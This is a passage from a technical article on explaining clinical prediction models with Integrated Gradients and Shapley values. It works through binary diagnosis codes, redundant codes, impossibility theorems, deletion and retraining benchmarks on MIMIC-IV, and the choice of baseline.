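- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's score, measured from zero, is proportional to its size. For the patient with three codes, for example, the embedding entry of 1.5 scored three times as much as an entry of 0.5.
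- Symmetric monotonicity: if the gradient for one input is nowhere larger than the gradient for another, anywhere between the baseline and the record, its score per unit of change is not larger either. The axiom applies even when the two inputs belong to different models.
- Distribution of monomials: when the output is a product of powers, such as x₁²x₂, the inputs share it in proportion to their exponents. A continuity condition extends this rule from polynomials to other smooth functions.

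These results support the method only to the extent that one accepts the distinctive axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since Friedman and Hervé Moulin showed in 1999 that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

The axioms also leave open how abruptly scores can change between similar inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs, the ratio of the change in a score to the change in the input may have no fixed limit. A limit exists if the gradient changes at a limited rate. This matters more for images and laboratory values than for diagnosis codes, because a patient's list of codes cannot change by a tiny amount.

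### Codes take only two values

The rule about exponents is a problem for diagnosis codes, because 0 and 1 do not change when they are squared. A model with the output x₁x₂ and a model with the output x₁²x₂ agree on every possible patient and differ only at fractional inputs:

| First code | Second code | x₁x₂ | x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
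| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

For a patient with both codes and an all-zero baseline, both inputs equal α along the path. In the first model, the gradient for each code is the value of the other code, α, which averages 1/2, so each code scores 1/2. In the second model, the gradient for the first code is 2x₁x₂, or 2α², which averages 2/3, and the gradient for the second code is x₁², or α², which averages 1/3. The codes tie in one model, and in the other the first code scores twice as much as the second, even though the two models can't be distinguished using any collection of patient records.

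This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only to networks that agree on every input, including fractional ones, and these two disagree halfway along the path. The other axioms also hold.

Larger exponents can make the split arbitrarily uneven. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a product in which the first input has an exponent of 100 and the second an exponent of 1, so Integrated Gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the total. They find this fair and call an equal split naive. Their view is reasonable for a continuous quantity, since doubling the first input multiplies the output by 2¹⁰⁰. But a diagnosis code recorded as 0 or 1 keeps the same value when raised to either power, so the exponent doesn't change the output for any patient.

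The scores can even be non-zero when the codes have no effect on any real patient's logit. Consider a logit of 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂. For every real patient, either x₁ or 1 − x₁ is zero, so the logit is always zero. But for a patient with both codes, Integrated Gradients gives −1 to the first and 1 to the second. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because the logit does depend on both codes at fractional values. If this function is added to x₁x₂, linearity gives scores of −0.5 and 1.5. The first code now has a negative score, although adding it to a real patient's record never lowers the logit. Non-decreasing positivity doesn't rule this out, because the logit falls as x₁ approaches 1 through values that no patient has.

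A trained network may well behave more regularly than these made-up functions. But its training data contain no fractional codes, so training does not directly correct its behavior on them. Half-size embeddings have the same problem. Measuring how much this distorts the scores of real models requires experiments that vary the path.

### Shapley values and Owen's theorem

Shapley values avoid fractional inputs. Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For a patient's record, the calculation starts with the baseline and adds the codes one at a time, crediting each code with the resulting change in output. A code's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In both x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂, whichever code is added second gets a credit of 1, so each code scores 1/2. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022)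 notes that Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners of a cube, while Integrated Gradients follows the cube's main diagonal.

For yes/no inputs, the equal split is the only acceptable one if the scores may depend only on the outputs for real combinations of codes. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of codes, with no exponents. In each product, the dummy axiom gives zero to the codes that do not appear, and symmetry and completeness divide the product equally among those that do. Linearity then adds up the results, so four of the six axioms determine every score. Integrated Gradients satisfies the same four axioms and can give a different answer only because it also uses the outputs for inputs between yes and no.

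Guillermo Owen found the link between the two methods in 1972. His idea was to extend a yes/no function to fractional inputs in one particular way, by treating each fraction as a probability. Suppose each code i is present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The average output is then

f(x) = Σ_S v(S) × ∏_{i in S} xᵢ × ∏_{i not in S} (1 − xᵢ)

where S runs over all subsets of the patient's codes and v(S) is the model's output for a record that contains only the codes in S. This function is the multilinear extension. Owen's theorem, as stated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the Shapley value of code i equals

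φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt

This is the Integrated Gradients formula with an all-zero baseline, applied to f instead of the network's own output at fractional inputs. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) gives the same result in terms of probability, as the average effect of adding code i when each of the other codes is included with probability t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1.

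*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves that the multilinear extension is unique, so the outputs for real combinations of codes determine it. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ both have the extension x₁x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore matches the Shapley values whenever the network's output is a straight-line function of each code with the others held fixed.

A sigmoid is enough to break this condition, although the effect can be small. For the patient with three codes, the exact Shapley values are 0.090 for diabetes, 0.161 for abdominal pain and 0 for cataract. Integrated Gradients gave 0.084, 0.167 and 0.

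### Choosing between the two methods

Calculating exact Shapley values for a patient with 26 diagnosis codes means running the model on every subset of those codes, about 67 million runs, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orderings of the codes. Integrated Gradients needs only one run per step of the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that Shapley values require inputs the network may never have seen in training, because they combine parts of the record with parts of the baseline. This objection is serious for images, where such an input is a photograph with scattered pixels blacked out, but weaker for diagnosis codes. Coders leave out so many conditions that a record with a few codes missing still looks real, unlike a record of half-size embeddings. Some subsets of codes are odd, though, such as a complication of diabetes with no code for diabetes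 itself.

Integrated Gradients has an advantage over the Shapley value when researchers merge codes. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃ and the first two codes are different labels for one disease. Both methods give each code 1/3, so the disease gets 2/3 in total. If a researcher replaces the two labels with a single input y that switches both on together, the output becomes y²x₃. Integrated Gradients still gives the disease 2/3, and the chain rule guarantees that merging preserves the total for any inputs that move together along the path. The Shapley value of the disease drops to 1/2 because the calculation now has two players instead of three.

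The exponent in this example may also mean that the disease counts twice because it enters the model through two codes. Whether it should count twice is debatable, because the number of codes may reflect how finely the ICD divides a disease rather than how much the disease contributes to the risk. In that case, the Shapley value for the merged input is the more natural answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example of the same kind of disagreement. The output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because only that input limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

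### Redundant codes

Clinical records often contain several codes that tell the model the same thing. The codes for type 2 diabetes, long-term insulin use and diabetic eye disease all indicate that a patient has diabetes. Suppose a model needs only one of k such codes, with the output

F(x) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ)

The function 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ) is 1 if the patient has at least one of the k codes and 0 otherwise. Its gradient for the first code is the product of the other brackets, (1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ). At a fraction α of the way along the straight path from an all-zero baseline to a record with all k codes, this gradient equals (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹. Its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is 1/k, and by symmetry every code scores 1/k. The function is multilinear, so the Shapley values are the same.

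With k = 3, each code scores 1/3, yet deleting any one of them changes nothing, because the other two are still there. Other models give the same three scores to a patient with all three codes but respond differently to a deletion:

| How the model uses the codes | Output | Score for each code | Fall in output when one code is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one code is enough | 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) | 1/3 | 0 |
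| The codes add up | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three codes are necessary | x₁x₂x₃ | 1/3 | 1 |

A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a deletion would have no effect or remove the whole prediction.

Redundancy also affects ranked lists. Suppose the model adds 0.4 to its output for jaundice. By linearity, jaundice scores 0.4 and ranks above each of the three diabetes codes, although diabetes as a whole contributes 1. At a hospital that records diabetes under a single code, that code scores 1 and ranks first, even though the model and the patients' illnesses are the same. Adding up the scores of related codes solves this, but someone has to decide which codes belong together. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when the codes are also correlated in the training data, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

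The equal split depends on how the network combines the codes. A network could also compute "either code is enough" by taking the larger of the two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), which agrees with the formula above for every real patient. But for a patient with both codes, the two inputs are equal all along the path, and the maximum has no gradient where its inputs are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Integrated Gradients is undefined in this case.

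Software will return scores anyway. A network can compute the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and most software sets the gradient of a ReLU to 0 when its input is 0. The first code then scores 0 and the second scores 1. Writing the maximum as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ instead reverses the scores. Symmetry and implementation invariance both fail here because they hold only where the method is defined.

An exact tie is unlikely in a trained network, but a near tie gives an equally lopsided result. If the network computes max(x₁, 1.01x₂), Integrated Gradients gives the second code a score of 1.01 and the first a score of 0. The Shapley values are 0.51 and 0.5, which better reflect that the two codes are almost interchangeable.

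Scores for pairs of codes can reveal redundancy that scores for single codes don't show. The Shapley–Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as a generalisation of Shapley values to groups of inputs, is one way to compute them. When either of two codes is enough, the index for pairs gives each code 1 and the pair −1, and the negative score shows that the codes overlap. When both codes are necessary, each gets 0 and the pair gets 1. The drawback is that the list of scores gets long, since a patient with 26 codes has 325 pairs.

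### An impossibility theorem

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They showed that someone who sees only the scores from any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when predicting how the model would respond to a change in an input.

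An example with a single continuous input shows why. Suppose the input is a patient's level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, with a baseline of 0 and a reading of 3. In model A, the predicted risk rises by 0.1 per unit, from 0 to 0.3. In model B, it rises from 0 to 0.5 at a reading of 2, then falls to 0.3 at a reading of 3 and keeps falling. By completeness, bilirubin scores 0.3 in both models, so the score cannot show that a slightly higher reading would raise the predicted risk in model A but lower it in model B.

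The theorem and this example depend on the same assumptions. The input must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, so that the model's output can rise and fall in between. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain both kinds of behaviour, as neural networks easily are.

"No better than random guessing" refers here to the task of deciding from the scores whether a higher reading would raise the risk. Someone who ignores the scores and randomly answers "yes" 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the cases where the answer is yes and in 30% of the cases where it is no. For any such guesser, the two rates add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the scores can bring the sum above 100% when each rate is taken from the model in the class where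 it is lowest. This rules out a guarantee across the whole class, but it does not show that scores are uninformative for the networks that hospitals actually train, which may be far from the worst case.

The result applies to several practical tasks, including finding spurious features (inputs that a model uses but should not) and recourse (finding a change that would reverse a decision). The theorem does not cover some questions. For a very small change, the plain gradient gives the answer. In a linear model, an input has the same effect everywhere, so its score does show what a change would do, but the coefficients already show this without an attribution method. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a general pattern in which researchers can prove that explanation methods work in simple settings,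 where people hardly need them, but the guarantees are of little use for deep networks with many inputs.

A diagnosis code in a multi-hot vector also falls outside the theorem, because it has only two values, and with an all-zero baseline a recorded code can only change to its baseline value. This exemption offers limited reassurance, since the three models in the table above have identical scores but respond completely differently when a code is deleted. Age and laboratory values are not exempt if they enter the model as numbers. Embeddings are also continuous, but few people want to know what a slightly different embedding would do.

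Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For diagnosis codes this can take little computation. Finding the effect of deleting each of 26 codes separately takes 27 runs, including one for the full record, which is fewer than the 50 gradient calculations Captum uses by default. The user still has to choose the right deletions. In the model where any one diabetes code is enough, deleting the codes one at a time would suggest that diabetes is irrelevant, but deleting all three together would lower the output from 1 to 0.

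### Attribution as an answer to a narrower question

Defenders of attribution can reply that the scores were never meant to predict the effect of a change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction among its inputs, and treats methods that disagree as answering different questions rather than making errors. Its example is the product x₁x₂ for an input of (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both results correctly divide a difference in output, but in clinical terms the (0, 0) baseline compares the patient with someone who has neither code, and the (1, 0) baseline with someone who has only the first.

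The reply is sound as a defence of the mathematics, and it is consistent with the impossibility theorem. In the bilirubin example, 0.3 correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline in both models. The theorem shows only that this number cannot be used to answer a different question.

It is less convincing as a defence of how researchers use the scores. As with the patient with three codes, dividing the total does not show how far the prediction depends on any one code. Even the division has no single answer when two codes matter only in combination. The output for x₁x₂ rises by 1 only when both codes are present, so no part of the rise belongs to either code alone. Completeness still requires the method to divide the rise, and for Integrated Gradients the division can depend on outputs at fractional inputs that no patient has.

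## Tests of whether the scores reflect the model

Integrated Gradients can satisfy every axiom and still misrepresent a particular network, so researchers also test its scores by experiment. Because nobody knows the true scores for a network trained on hospital records, they usually run a deletion test, removing the highest-scored codes and checking whether the predicted risk falls.

### The deletion test

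For one patient, the test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full record and note the predicted probability.
2. Rank the codes by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the codes at the top of the ranking, such as the top 10%, and run the model again.
4. Record how far the probability has fallen.
5. Remove the same number of randomly chosen codes from the full record, and record that fall too.

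The researcher repeats this for many patients and often for several percentages of codes removed. If the ranking reflects the model, removing the top codes should lower the probability more than removing random ones.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in step 4, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only the top codes. Lower is better here, because a record cut down to the codes that matter should give nearly the same prediction. For the patient with diabetes, abdominal pain and cataract, the predicted risk was 0.269, and a test with a single code gives these results:

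| Code ranked first | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only that code | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 0.047 | 0.222 | 0.119 | 0.150 |
| Diabetes | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0.222 |
| Cataract | 0.269 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.251 |
| Average for a random choice | | 0.124 | | 0.207 |

Integrated Gradients ranks abdominal pain first, which is the best choice on both measures. Multiplying the plain gradient by the embedding also ranks it first, even though those scores add up to more than double the true rise in risk. The test depends only on the order of the codes, so it can't detect errors in the size of the scores.

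Papers word sufficiency differently. Fan and colleagues describe it as the fall after removing the features that a method deems irrelevant. This is the same as keeping only the top features if "irrelevant" covers everything else in the record. Removing only the lowest-ranked code, cataract, would give a fall of 0 instead of 0.150, and the two figures would not be comparable.

When codes are ranked by absolute value, a correct negative score can lower comprehensiveness. Suppose the patient also has the check-up code, which lowers the risk to 0.119. Its score is −0.051, so it ranks level with diabetes, which scores 0.051. Deleting the check-up code raises the risk by 0.150, which counts as a comprehensiveness of −0.150 even though the score had the correct sign. Researchers who rank by absolute value should therefore measure only the size of the change in risk.

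### The PyHealth benchmark

The most direct evidence on clinical networks comes from a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in March 2026. They trained networks on ICD codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each of these three tasks they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer, giving nine model-task pairs.

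They compared Integrated Gradients, run with 50 steps, against five other methods and a random ranking on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the record. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from similarly altered copies. GIM changes how gradients pass through attention layers, where one part of the network can compensate for a change in another. The Chefer method weights a network's attention by its gradients and needs attention layers, so it applied to only six of the nine pairs.

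The benchmark combines the two measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). In the example, ranking abdominal pain first scores 0.222 × 0.850, or 0.19, and ranking cataract first scores 0. The table counts the pairs in which one method had the higher score:

| Method | Integrated Gradients beat it in | It beat random ranking in |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
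| DeepLIFT | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| GIM | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Integrated Gradients always came first or close behind the leader. This consistency is the strongest result in its favour, since three established methods sometimes did worse than chance. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a network with attention. The nine pairs are not independent trials, however, because they share one hospital's data and two of the three networks are nearly the same.

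The methods differ more in speed. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They describe Integrated Gradients as 36% faster than LIME, which implies roughly 41 to 47 hours, or a little over a second per patient. The Chefer method was about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients, so it would need about three hours. They recommend the Chefer method for networks with attention and consider Integrated Gradients worth the computing time for networks without attention.

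Some of the networks predicted poorly. The transformer predicted length of stay with an accuracy of 24%, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two networks, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this is why the Chefer method did badly for the transformer on that task. The DKA networks had accuracies of at least 99.5%, but mainly because DKA is rare. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.06 and 0.17 out of 1.

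The transformer's accuracy and F1 score imply that at most about 0.34% of the DKA test samples were cases, so a random thousand would contain three or four at most. The DKA results are therefore almost entirely about patients without the condition. Four of the nine pairs involve a network that was weak in one of these ways. An attribution can be faithful to a bad model, but a hospital has little reason to use such a model. The mortality networks were much better, with areas under the curve of 0.94 to 0.96.

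### What deletion can hide

When deleting codes lowers the predicted probability, the network may only be reacting to a record unlike those it was trained on. This is more likely with sufficiency, which may leave a long hospital stay with only two or three codes. Comparing with random deletion helps, since both records lose the same number of codes, but it does not fully solve the problem, because removing diabetes and leaving its complications makes a stranger record than removing an unrelated cataract.

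Redundant codes can make a correct ranking score badly. If a model needs only any one of a patient's three diabetes codes, deleting the top-ranked one doesn't change the prediction, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only that code doesn't change the prediction either, so sufficiency is 0, which is the perfect score. The combined score used in the PyHealth benchmark is then 0 × 1 = 0, the same as for a ranking that put an irrelevant code first.

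The replacement value also affects which method wins. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit for each unit of potassium in the blood and 1.5 for a jaundice code. A patient has jaundice and a potassium of 4.2, and the average potassium is 4.0. The scores and the effects of deletion both depend on the reference:

| Reference value for potassium | Score for potassium | Score for jaundice | Fall in logit when potassium goes to the reference |
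|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

If the test replaces deleted values with zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gets the order right and the version with an average baseline gets it wrong. If the test uses the average, the result is reversed. A method therefore has an advantage when its baseline matches the test's replacement value, even if that value makes no medical sense, such as a potassium of zero in a living patient.

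Fan and colleagues do not state what replaced the removed inputs or which baseline they used for Integrated Gradients. PyHealth's default baseline sets laboratory values to 0.01, so a test that removed them by setting them to zero would have favoured Integrated Gradients. The Chefer method has no baseline and could not have benefited, which makes its four wins over Integrated Gradients more convincing. Wu and colleagues include interpretability metrics in the toolkit, so users can repeat such tests on their own models, ideally with more than one replacement value.

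### Retraining after deletion

One way to address the off-data problem, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well, train a new network, and measure how much worse it predicts. Records with gaps are then no longer off-data, because the new network was trained on records with similar gaps.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied this test to networks that use the first 24 hours of data to predict death in hospital. They used 43,005 intensive-care stays and 164 features, of which 33 were yes/no flags for chronic conditions derived from ICD codes. They ranked the features by the absolute values of their scores, replaced between 10% and 100% of them with their training-data averages, and retrained the networks at each level.

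The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to uncommon outcomes, roughly averaged over all levels of deletion. Lower values are better, because deleting the right features should reduce the new network's accuracy more. The LSTM and IMV-LSTM are recurrent networks, and the TCN is a convolutional network.

| Ranking | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
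|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Plain gradient | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Feature ablation | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

As in the PyHealth benchmark, Integrated Gradients did better than the random ranking on all four networks, but only narrowly on the TCN. It did worse than the plain gradient on two of them. Feature ablation and ArchDetect, which change one input at a time, did far better on every network. Feature ablation replaces a single input with a baseline value and records the change in the output. ArchDetect starts from an all-zero record and adds a single input.

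The baseline probably hurt Integrated Gradients' results. Meng and colleagues drew it at random between 0 and 1, while the test replaced deleted features with their averages. A random baseline makes little sense for a yes/no flag such as a chronic condition, because a value like 0.6 doesn't describe any patient. But feature ablation used the same kind of random baseline and still did much better, so the baseline can't fully explain Integrated Gradients' poor results.

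Fan and colleagues did not test any method that changes one input at a time, so their benchmark can't show whether Integrated Gradients would beat one. Such methods are practical for a patient with 26 codes but slower for hourly data, where 164 features over 24 hours give 3,936 inputs. Their results also depend on how they are implemented. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, occlusion, which replaces blocks of neighbouring inputs, did about as badly as the random ranking.

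The two benchmarks appear to disagree about attention because they tested different methods. One tested the network's own attention weights, which scored 0.533 on the IMV-LSTM, worse than Integrated Gradients at 0.465. The other tested the Chefer method, which also uses the gradients, so an attention head counts for more when the output is sensitive to it. The disagreement about Shapley values is harder to explain. Kernel SHAP always beat the random ranking in the PyHealth benchmark, while the sampling estimate that Meng and colleagues used was no better than random on most networks. A small number of random orderings may give a poor estimate when there are 3,936 inputs.

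Retraining is also flawed because it tests a new network instead of the one that was scored. Suppose the original network relies entirely on jaundice, and Integrated Gradients correctly ranks it first. After the researcher deletes jaundice everywhere, the new network may learn to use a code for bile-duct obstruction and predict almost as well. The test then counts the correct score as a mistake. Retraining measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, and medical data contain a lot of duplicate information. The transformer scored 0.686 with all its data and averaged about 0.662 under random deletion.

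Replacing a deleted value with the average can also reveal the original value. If 5% of patients have a condition, the average of its yes/no flag is 0.05, which never occurs in the original data. When a method ranks the flag highly mainly in patients who have the condition, the retrained network can learn to treat 0.05 as "yes". Deleting the flag then removes less information than it appears to, which again makes a good ranking look worse. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Meng and colleagues had to retrain about 500 networks to cover all the methods, networks and levels of deletion in their comparison.

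### Other medical comparisons

BenchXAI, a benchmark by Jacqueline Metsch and Anne-Christin Hauschild, covers clinical data, medical images and signals, and biomolecular data. It repeats each comparison over many random splits into training and test data, so the result does not depend on a single split. Metsch (2025) reports in *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine* that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants that combine such methods with Shapley values did consistently well across data types.

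This agrees with the PyHealth benchmark about Integrated Gradients but not about DeepLIFT. The choice of networks may explain the difference. In the PyHealth benchmark, DeepLIFT did worse than chance on attention-based networks, and Metsch lists support for those networks as future work.

Another clinical benchmark instead compared explanations with events that the hospital had recorded. In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes the output back through the network, but not Integrated Gradients. Their 2023 preprint, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, describes the models, which used vital signs to predict whether a ward patient would trigger an alarm within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement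 set off each alarm.

Brankovic and colleagues compared the top-scored feature with the recorded trigger for correctly predicted alarms. The two matched in 48% of cases for a tree-based model explained with SHAP. For a neural network, they matched in 69% of cases with SHAP and 73% with deep Taylor decomposition. In many of the mismatches, the top-scored feature was length of stay, which can never set off an alarm. When the researchers excluded cases with an administrative feature at the top, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80% for all three combinations of model and explanation method.

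This test measures whether an explanation identifies the coming problem, which is what a nurse or doctor wants to know. A mismatch can occur because the explanation is unfaithful or because the model predicts alarms from indirect signals, and the test cannot distinguish the two. If the tree-based model did rely on length of stay, SHAP correctly ranked it first.

Other recent medical comparisons also leave out Integrated Gradients. *Explainability in action*, a 2026 benchmark on four healthcare tables, tests SHAP, LIME and three other methods. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measured on small tables about diabetes and heart disease, to argue for their own method. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, warn that relying on one or a few metrics risks selection bias and hides disagreements between metrics.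 This warning also applies to the PyHealth benchmark, because its table of wins is based on one combined score.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid deletion by using synthetic patients. They might generate 10,000 records and label a patient as having cancer only if the record contains both jaundice and weight loss. They would then train a network on these records and check whether Integrated Gradients ranks those two codes above all the others. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* did something similar for text classifiers, inserting artificial words that determined the label.

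The researcher knows the rule that produced the labels but not necessarily the rule the network learned. If nearly every synthetic patient with jaundice also has a code for bile-duct obstruction, the network may use that code instead of the jaundice code, and a faithful attribution will look wrong. Testing the network on patients who have only one of the two codes would show which it uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) addresses this problem by pairing synthetic data with models whose inner workings are known. It argues that many other evaluation metrics are only heuristics and may rank attribution methods incorrectly.

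A code can also improve the network's predictions without being related to the outcome. Suppose cancer causes fatigue, but doctors also record fatigue in healthy people who visit often. A check-up code that marks frequent visitors doesn't predict cancer by itself, but the network can use it to discount fatigue in those patients. The code's negative score would be faithful to the model, yet a test that accepts only causes of cancer as correct answers would count it as an error.

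The network's behaviour at fractional inputs can make Integrated Gradients split the credit for jaundice and weight loss unevenly. An uneven split would pass a test that requires only that both codes rank above the rest, but fail one that requires equal scores.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested explanation methods on simple images, time series and tables for which the correct answers were known. On images, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient performed best, with almost identical results, but they still failed to give the right importance to particular parts of an object. On time series, methods that mask part of the sequence and observe the output did particularly well. This is consistent with the intensive-care data, where changing a single input also worked well, but neither result comes from a sequence of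 diagnosis codes.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on synthetic data with known explanations and found that correlation between inputs affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. Quality also fell as the number of features grew. Health records have thousands of possible codes, many of them strongly correlated, so good results on a small table with independent columns may not carry over to health records.

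Tools for more realistic tests exist. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) came with public code that generates synthetic health records and trains models on them. The code tests explanations based on broader medical concepts, but a researcher could use the same approach to plant individual diagnosis codes and score them with Integrated Gradients.

### Randomizing the network's weights

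If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the learned weights with random ones. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized image networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared the attributions before and after. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Some popular methods produced nearly the same pictures for a trained network and one with random weights.

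With Integrated Gradients, the ranking of the pixels changed, but the pictures still showed the outline of the object, because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright parts of the image can therefore stand out whatever the network has learned.

The randomization check can itself mislead. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that random noise passes it easily, since the noise is different every time. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves the strongest signals from the lower layers in place. These signals still tend to have a large effect on the output, so even a faithful attribution should change only partly.

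The same thing can happen with diagnosis codes if the researcher randomizes the network but keeps the embeddings. In the three-code example, the embedding for abdominal pain is (1.5, 0.5), which is about 2.2 times as long as the embeddings for diabetes and cataract. If the two weights that follow point in a random direction, the absolute score for abdominal pain will on average be about 2.2 times as large as that of each other code, so abdominal pain will often rank first in a network that has learned nothing about risk.

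With multi-hot vectors and an all-zero baseline, absent codes score zero both before and after randomization, so the two sets of scores would look almost identical when compared over the whole list of codes. For coded records, the check is informative only if the researcher also randomizes the embeddings and compares the scores of the codes the patient has.

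## Experiments on the choice of baseline and path

Changing the baseline can make a neutral code look protective, as the unknown token did with cataract in the three-code example. A padding token whose embedding entries add up to 0.5 has the same effect when the scores are computed for the probability. Three padding tokens give u = 1.5, so the baseline output is sigmoid(−2.5), or 0.076, which leaves a rise of 0.193 to divide among the codes. Each code's share depends on how far the sum of its embedding entries is above or below 0.5. Diabetes therefore scores 0.064, abdominal pain 0.193 and cataract −0.064, compared with 0.084, 0.167 and 0 for an all-zero baseline.

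Both sets of scores are calculated correctly. The first compares the patient with an empty record, and the second with three padding tokens, which slightly raise the predicted risk in this model.

### One patient, five baselines

The table gives the same patient's scores for five baselines. The average embedding is assumed to add 1 to u. The row for real patients averages the scores from two comparisons, one with a patient who has only diabetes and one with a patient who has only a routine check-up, which lowers u by 1. In that row, the codes enter the model as a multi-hot vector.

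| Baseline | Baseline risk | Diabetes | Abdominal pain | Cataract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Padding token | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.193 | −0.064 |
| Average embedding | 0.269 | 0 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
| Two real patients | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Same record without abdominal pain | 0.047 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |

Abdominal pain ranks first with every baseline. Depending on the baseline, however, diabetes either raises the risk or scores zero, and cataract is either neutral or strongly protective. The sign of a weak code's score therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

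"Absence" means something different in each row. An all-zeros multi-hot vector represents a patient with no diagnoses. In an embedding space, the zero vector belongs to no code, so it represents the lack of any signal. Padding means that the record has no entry at that position. Networks usually skip padded positions, so training may never have adjusted the padding embedding. Using it as a baseline makes the network process an input it normally skips.

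Lee and colleagues used padding as the baseline, but they also had a separate token for visits without any codes. That token might be a better baseline, because the network was trained on real records in which it represented an absence of clinical information.

A mask token is available when a transformer was pretrained by hiding random codes and predicting them from the rest. The token marks a code that is present but hidden, so a baseline of 26 mask tokens represents a patient with 26 unknown diagnoses, whom the model may already score as ill. In language models, the mask token can be closer to neutral than padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output for inputs made up entirely of one token. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for padding, but with a single token it was about the same for both (1.36 and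 1.40). Developers of clinical models can make the same check by running the model once on each baseline.

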